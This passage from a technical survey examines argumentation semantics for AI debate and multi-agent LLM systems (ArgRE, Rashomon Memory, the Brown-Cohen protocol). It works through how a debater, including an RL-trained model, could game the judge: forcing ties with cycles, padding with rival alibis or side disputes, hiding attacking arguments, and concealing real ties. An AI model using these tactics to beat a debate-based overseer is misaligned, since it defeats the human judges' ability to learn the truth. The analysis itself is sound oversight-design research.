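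In the new protocol, Bob doesn't need to find the false subclaim. If exactly one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which, he can give each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate will be off by only 0.1, and if she repeats the trick it will be off by at most 0.01. She gains very little, and Bob wins because neither of them can locate a flaw.

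Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this with little more computation than Alice uses. An honest Alice can also win if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities make little difference to the conclusion. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested the protocol by training language models with reinforcement learning on long texts with verifiable answers. They describe the outcome as a misalignment of incentives, although they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

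The proofs make the strong assumption that a problem breaks down into a fixed number of levels. Human judgement supplies the correct answers at the bottom level, and the correct answers at each higher level follow from those one level below. Since reasons always come from a lower level, no claim can support itself, directly or through others. The protocol therefore assumes, rather than produces, the acyclic order that the commenters on market making argued about.

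A dishonest Alice might still offer a claim as its own subclaim. Bob can give it the same probability both times, so she gains nothing on average by repeating it, and each round brings her closer to the human judge. This protects Bob against a prover who tries to argue in a circle on a problem that breaks down into levels. It doesn't show that a dispute about history or policy breaks down in this way.

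Circular attacks fit this protocol better than they fit the other versions of debate. Bob estimates the probability of each subclaim in order, taking the earlier answers into account. He can give Smith's report of rain a 50% chance of being true, and Jones's report of sunshine no chance if Smith's is true. He can therefore express the tie as a probability without choosing a winner. But the theory also assumes that every subclaim has a correct answer. This holds for Smith and Jones, because it either rained or it didn't, but not for three speakers in a circle who each say that the next one's statement is false.

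Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest making arguments stable by settling each claim by a vote over many pieces of evidence. This requires enough of the evidence to be independent, which the protocol doesn't check. If two newspapers each printed a story because the other had, the debaters might count this circular support as two independent sources.

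## Turning a circular debate into a verdict

A program that computes a verdict from an attack graph needs an explicit rule for settling ties, whereas a human judge can rely on instinct. In several recent systems, language models write the arguments and decide which attack which, and a semantics then determines which arguments to accept. Most of these systems either prevent cycles or have encountered only simple ones.

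### Negotiating software requirements

Cheng, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ArgRE*, describe a system that drafts requirements for software. Five AI agents speak for safety, efficiency, energy use, security and privacy, and legal and ethical responsibility. They negotiate in pairs, and a program turns the record into an attack graph using three main rules:

- A critique attacks the proposal it rejects.
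- A revised proposal attacks the version it replaces.
- A revised proposal attacks the critique it answers.

Under each rule, a later move attacks an earlier one, so no cycle can form. Across five projects, the graphs averaged 20.4 arguments, and grounded and preferred semantics accepted the same arguments, 12.4 on average.

The number of moves can affect the result even without a cycle. In the paper's main example, the safety agent for a self-driving car wants 500 milliseconds to check the sensor data, and the efficiency agent objects that the car has only 30. The safety agent revises its proposal twice, and the efficiency agent accepts the second revision. The second revision defeats the first, and the efficiency agent's acceptance defeats its own original objection. The 500-millisecond proposal then has no undefeated attacker, so the grounded extension contains both it and the second revision,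 which was meant to replace it. Cheng and colleagues keep the original as a record of what the safety agent first wanted, and merge the two at a later stage. Another remedy would be to have each revision attack every earlier version.

An arbitration round was added to study cycles. When accepted proposals from different negotiations compete for the same resource, the two agents criticise each other's proposals, which creates a mutual attack. With this round, about a quarter of the arguments were in cycles. On average, grounded semantics accepted 9.6 of 21.8 arguments, and preferred semantics accepted 13.4.

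If there are several preferred extensions, the program adds up preset weights for the arguments in each and chooses the one with the highest total. The requirements it accepted this way covered 86.2% of the applicable regulatory clauses, compared with 78.3% under grounded semantics. Accepting more requirements will usually cover more clauses, so the higher figure doesn't show that the program resolved the conflicts correctly.

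In the self-driving project, a fast processing method conflicted with a limit on power use. Grounded semantics left out both and flagged the gap for a person to review. Preferred semantics kept the fast method. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to ranking safety first, efficiency second and energy use third, but the weights they report are 0.3 for safety and 0.175 for each of the other four aims, so efficiency doesn't rank above energy use.

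The other four projects used equal weights of 0.2, so the heaviest extension was the one with the most arguments. Suppose two arguments attack each other and one side splits its argument in two, with both halves taking part in the mutual attack. That side's extension now weighs 0.4 against 0.2, and it wins without saying anything new. *The Argument is the Explanation* (2025) describes a program that also prefers larger consistent sets. This preference may suit the risk assessments the program was built for, where attacks are rare, but in a debate it would reward padding.

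Cheng and colleagues' cyclicity index is the share of arguments that belong to a strongly connected component with more than one member. It doesn't count a self-attacking argument that shares no cycle with any other argument. In the self-attack example, where s attacks itself and t, the index is 0, the same as for a graph with no cycles. Grounded and preferred semantics still agree whenever the index is 0, so the omission doesn't affect the paper's comparison. But an index of 0 doesn't guarantee that a stable extension exists or that stage semantics and CF2 will agree with the grounded extension. The index also doesn't distinguish odd cycles from even ones.

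The number of cycles depends partly on a confidence threshold. A language model also looks for conflicts between proposals from different negotiations and gives each a confidence score. The main experiments kept only attacks that scored at least 0.85, and none did. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 added 18 attacks to the self-driving project and put 32% of its arguments in cycles. The developer's choice of threshold may therefore affect whether two proposals tie.

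### Showing the disagreement

*Rashomon Memory* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) handles ties differently. Three AI agents record a company's dealings with a client, one concerned with the relationship, one with risk and one with finance. When someone asks a question, each agent proposes an answer and may attack the others' answers. If the grounded extension contains one answer, the system presents it. If it contains several, the system combines them. If it is empty, the system shows all the answers and explains how they conflict.

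In a small demonstration, Sadowski and Chudziak tried four questions. When they asked how to prepare for a quarterly review, each of the three agents attacked the other two. The grounded extension was empty, and each answer formed its own preferred extension, so the system showed all three answers. Sadowski and Chudziak do not claim that the system improves decisions.

Showing every answer seems right when all three attack one another, but an empty grounded extension doesn't always mean that the answers are equally good. On another question, about the company's current risk exposure, the risk agent attacked both other answers, the finance agent attacked the relationship agent's answer, and the system presented only the risk agent's. If the finance agent had also attacked the risk agent's answer, every answer would have had an attacker, so the grounded extension would have been empty and the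 system would have shown all three. That would have included the relationship agent's answer, even though that agent attacked nobody and its answer would be in neither preferred extension.

The system could avoid this by showing only answers that belong to at least one preferred extension, here those from the risk and finance agents. But if three answers attacked one another in a one-way cycle, the only preferred extension would be empty and the system would show nothing.

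### Preventing cycles

Another option is to build graphs that can't contain cycles. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) does this in two ways. One is a fact-checking method that treats each retrieved passage as an argument and uses a model to score its credibility. When two passages contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the less credible one. Each passage in a chain of attacks is therefore less credible than the one before it, so the chain can never return to its start.

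If the scores are equal, the method records no attack. For example, if Smith's report of rain and Jones's report of sunshine are equally credible, the graph doesn't show their conflict, so both enter the grounded extension. A language model makes the final decision and receives all the passages and scores, so it may still detect the contradiction.

On CONFACT, a dataset of conflicting web pages, the method answered 80.3% of questions correctly with ten passages per question. The same language model scored 78.2% with the passages alone. On two other datasets, the method did slightly worse than the passages alone (77.9% against 78.0%, and 82.0% against 83.0%). In 73% to 94% of cases, depending on the dataset, the grounded extension contained all the passages and so did not distinguish between them. When Han and colleagues used the method only in the remaining cases, it beat the passages alone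 on all three datasets, though by only 0.2 points on CONFACT.

One method for judging debates builds a tree of arguments. Agents representing the original speakers write arguments for or against a claim, then further arguments about those. Each argument supports or attacks exactly one argument on the level above. A gradual semantics then calculates the claim's strength, starting from another model's direct judgement of the debate. Across six datasets, this method correctly judged 78.4% of outcomes, compared with 77.0% for the direct judgement alone. When the claim started from a neutral score instead, accuracy fell to 74.8%, which is lower than the direct judgement achieved alone.

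A tree can't represent two arguments that attack each other, so someone has to decide which is the attacker before calculating anything. *BoardroomAI* (2026) describes a system for group decisions that allows mutual rebuttals. It merges each strongly connected component into a single node, which removes the cycles and lets the program process the rest of the graph in order. But merging the two arguments about whether Nixon was a pacifist doesn't tell us which to accept. The system's 600-case benchmark uses only graphs without cycles.

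### Three tests for an arbitrary winner

A debater's win is arbitrary if it depends on something that has no bearing on who is right. We can check for this by making three changes to a debate:

1. **Names:** swapping the debaters' names should swap the verdict.
2. **Length:** adding one more argument of the same kind to a cycle should not change the verdict.
3. **Self-attack:** adding a self-attacking argument should not change the verdict on the other arguments.

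These tests are original to this comparison, and not everyone will accept them. The length test follows Baroni and Giacomin's view of cycles, so it won't suit someone who agrees with Bench-Capon that odd and even cycles deserve different treatment. The self-attack test gives the wrong result for Robert's pink elephant, where a self-attacking argument is a good reason for doubt.

The length test applies only to cycles that contain no self-attacking argument and that no outside argument attacks. An outside attack can turn a cycle into a chain, and the length of a chain matters for good reasons.

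An example shows why a self-attacker shouldn't count as a cycle of length one. Suppose everyone accepts an unattacked argument t, and we add s, which attacks itself and t. Under the self-attack test, we should still accept t. Now suppose the cycle has length two, so that s and a new argument r attack each other, and r attacks t. Under the length test, we would have to accept t here too, even though r defeats it and is as good as s. All the semantics compared below leave t undecided here.

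The comparison combines several extensions into one verdict as Cramer and Guillaume did. It accepts an argument only if every extension contains it, and rejects an argument only if every extension attacks it. It gives no verdict when there are no extensions.

### Eight semantics on the same examples

All eight semantics depend only on the pattern of attacks, so they pass the names test. When two arguments attack each other, swapping them gives the same graph, so a rule that passes the test can't make only one of them win. To choose between them, a program has to use information from outside the graph, such as who spoke first or which side has more weight.

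ArgRE's weights can fail the names test by design, since swapping the safety and energy agents may change the result. That is reasonable if the project's owner has ranked safety above energy use. But no such ranking exists for two debaters who disagree about a fact, so giving one of them more weight would assume the answer.

The table also shows the other two tests. In the witness example, three or four witnesses accuse one another in a circle, and q is the bystander's report. In the added-argument example, a and b attack each other, and b also attacks the self-attacker c. An arrow marks a change in the verdict.

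| | Mutual rebuttal (names) | q, from three to four witnesses (length) | t, before and after adding s (self-attack) | a against b, before and after adding c (self-attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | tie | undecided | accepted → undecided | tie |
| Preferred | tie | accepted → undecided | accepted → undecided | tie |
| Stable | tie | no verdict → undecided | accepted → no verdict | tie → b wins |
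| Semi-stable | tie | accepted → undecided | accepted → undecided | tie → b wins |
| Stage | tie | undecided | accepted | tie → b wins |
| Ideal | tie | accepted → undecided | accepted → undecided | tie |
| CF2 | tie | undecided | accepted | tie |
| Weakly preferred | tie | undecided | accepted | tie |

CF2 and weakly preferred semantics pass on all of these examples, but both fail on others. CF2 fails the length test because it rejects the argument about the red car when there are four witnesses but leaves it undecided when there are three. It also fails the self-attack test on an example from Cramer and van der Torre, in which a self-attacker joins two components and creates an extra extension. Weakly preferred semantics always passes the self-attack test, because deleting self-attackers never changes its results. But it fails the length test on the three-attackers example, where it accepts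 d but rejects it if a fourth attacker is added to the cycle.

The results for weakly preferred semantics don't carry over to every semantics based on weak admissibility. *A Principle-Based Analysis of Weakly Admissible Semantics* (Dauphin, Rienstra and van der Torre) gives an example in which a and b attack each other and b also attacks one member of a cycle of three arguments. Without the cycle, the only weakly grounded extension is empty. With the cycle, there are two weakly grounded extensions, one containing a and the other b, although the cycle attacks neither a nor b. The verdict is a tie in both cases, but a program that awards points for each extension would score the two cases differently.

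Grounded semantics passes the length test in general. Every argument in an unattacked cycle is undecided, however long the cycle is, so the length doesn't change the cycle's effect on the rest of the graph. Grounded semantics fails only the self-attack test, and it passes all three tests if we delete self-attackers first.

The drawback is that this combination leaves many disputes undecided. It can't conclude that Tom's flat was empty, even when we know one of the two conflicting sightings is right. So it seems best suited to debates where picking the wrong winner would be worse than picking none, provided a tie doesn't reward the debater who caused it.

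### What a losing debater gains from a tie

Suppose again that a weaker debater has a 10% chance of winning, but that the two sides now compete for one point, so the weaker debater expects 0.1 points and its opponent expects 0.9. Suppose also that the weaker debater can force a tie by creating a cycle, for example by making an argument that attacks the opponent's argument and that the opponent can only attack in return.

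The weaker debater's gain from the cycle depends on how the program scores several extensions and on whether training rewards a debater's own score or its lead over the opponent. Without the cycle, the weaker debater's expected lead is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. The table compares four rules, with two versions of the second.

| Scoring rule | Weaker debater's score | Gain in score | Gain in lead |
|---|---|---|---|
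| Only claims in every extension score | 0 | −0.10 | +0.80 |
| Equal share of the point for each extension | 0.50 | +0.40 | +0.80 |
| The same, with three rival versions of its argument | 0.75 | +0.65 | +1.30 |
| Draw, with half a point each | 0.50 | +0.40 | +0.80 |
| A further round, which settles 80% of ties | 0.18 | +0.08 | +0.16 |

### Scoring only what every extension contains

Under this rule, neither side scores in a mutual rebuttal. A debater rewarded only for its own score has no reason to force a tie, because it would give up its small chance of winning. But if training rewards its lead over its opponent, forcing a tie lowers its own expected score by 0.1 and its opponent's by 0.9, which improves its lead by 0.8.

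The choice of semantics can create a larger incentive. In the witness example, suppose one debater relies on A's report of rain and the other on the bystander's. With only these two reports, neither debater scores. If the second debater then introduces the circle of three accusations, that debater earns a full point under preferred semantics, whereas a circle of four would earn nothing.

### Sharing the point among extensions

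Dividing the point according to how many extensions support each side lets a debater gain points by contradicting itself. Suppose one debater argues that Tom was at home last night and the other that he was in Paris. These two arguments attack each other, so each debater gets half a point. The second debater then adds that Tom was in Rome, and that he was in Berlin. All four claims exclude one another, so there are four preferred extensions with one argument each. Three of them put Tom away from home, so the second debater's score rises to 0.75, even though three conflicting alibis should make us more suspicious than one.

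A debater can also gain from unresolved side disputes. Suppose arguments p and q attack each other, and there are k side disputes, each between two other arguments that attack each other. In each side dispute, one of the two arguments also attacks p.

1. There are 2ᵏ ways to choose one side in every dispute.
2. In all but one of these, at least one chosen argument attacks p, which leaves only q. This gives 2ᵏ − 1 extensions that contain q.
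3. In the remaining case, nothing chosen attacks p, so we can accept either p or q. This adds one extension for each.

So p appears in one of 2ᵏ + 1 extensions. Its share of the point is 1/2 with no side disputes, 1/3 with one, 1/5 with two and 1/9 with three. The debater defending q can raise its score from 0.5 to about 0.89 by adding three side disputes, without settling any of them. Switching to stable, semi-stable, stage, CF2 or weakly preferred semantics doesn't help, because they all give the same extensions here.

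Twenty side disputes would produce more than a million extensions. The program could calculate the shares directly in this simple example, but in general it may have to list the extensions. *Grounded Continuation* (2026), which presents a method for checking conversations with language models, notes that no known algorithm lists preferred extensions with only a polynomial delay between one and the next.

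### Calling it a draw

Splitting the point equally whenever neither side wins removes these advantages. Tom's three alibis earn half a point, the same as one alibi would, and the side disputes about p don't affect the score. But a debater that expects to lose still gains 0.4 points by forcing a draw.

A program could make draws worth less. If each debater gets v points for a draw, the weaker debater gains v − 0.1 by forcing one, so it has no reason to do so when v is 0.1 or less. But changing v doesn't affect a debater trained on its lead, because both debaters get the same score in a draw and the lead is 0.

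A low value also punishes debaters for reporting a real tie. Suppose the evidence is evenly balanced and each side has a 50% chance of persuading a judge to pick it. With v = 0.1, each debater expects a score of 0.5 from arguing for a win and only 0.1 from showing the judge that the evidence is balanced. Training would then encourage both to hide the tie.

### Holding a further round

The remaining option is to ask the debaters for something new that bears on the cycle. For the two arguments about Nixon, this might be a statement he made about war. If a new argument attacks one side and is not itself attacked, grounded semantics can settle the dispute.

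Suppose that the further round settles the tie with probability r, that the weaker debater still wins 10% of settled disputes, and that an unsettled dispute is a draw. The weaker debater's expected score is:

0.1r + 0.5(1 − r)

This is 0.4(1 − r) more than 0.1. If r is 0.8, the gain is 0.08. If r is 0, the gain is 0.4 and the further round gives no protection. If each round settles only half of the remaining ties, the gain is 0.2 after one round, 0.1 after two and 0.05 after three. Under either kind of training, a further round reduces the incentive to create a cycle only if new evidence is available and the debaters can't easily create another one.

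Deducting points from both debaters for the extra round could remove the rest of the gain. If r is 0.8 and each debater loses 0.08, the weaker debater's score no longer rises when it forces the tie. But the deduction doesn't change the gap between the two scores, because both sides lose the same amount. The program could instead penalize only the debater whose argument completes the cycle. In a mutual rebuttal, though, that is whoever replies to the first argument, and the reply may be correct. The penalty would then depend on who spoke first, which is unrelated to which answer is right.

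The systems described earlier already use forms of a further round to bring in information that the attack graph doesn't contain. With grounded semantics, ArgRE leaves conflicting requirements for a person to review, and Rashomon Memory reports that its recommendation depends on which of the company's priorities matters most. In a debate about a fact, the judge should ask for evidence instead of a preference.

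### Arguments that debaters keep to themselves

A program could also pick one extension and declare its side the winner. If it picks at random, each debater's expected score is the same as when the program splits the point among the extensions, so rival versions and side disputes help a debater in the same way.

In *Argumentation Mechanism Design for Preferred Semantics*, Pan, Larson and Rahwan study a related problem in which each participant privately knows some of the arguments. They show that, in general, no rule for selecting among preferred extensions can be both unbiased and strategy-proof, meaning that participants can do no better than to truthfully reveal what they know.

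Grounded semantics avoids the selection problem because it has only one extension, but it is strategy-proof only under certain conditions. In *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé identify these conditions for participants who each want a particular argument accepted. They also consider participants who can both hide and invent arguments.

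A simple case shows why conditions are necessary. Suppose a debater wants the judge to accept a, and only that debater knows of an argument b that attacks it. If the debater reveals b, grounded semantics rejects a. If the debater hides b, a has no attackers and the debater wins, even though the graph passes all three tests because it has no cycles.
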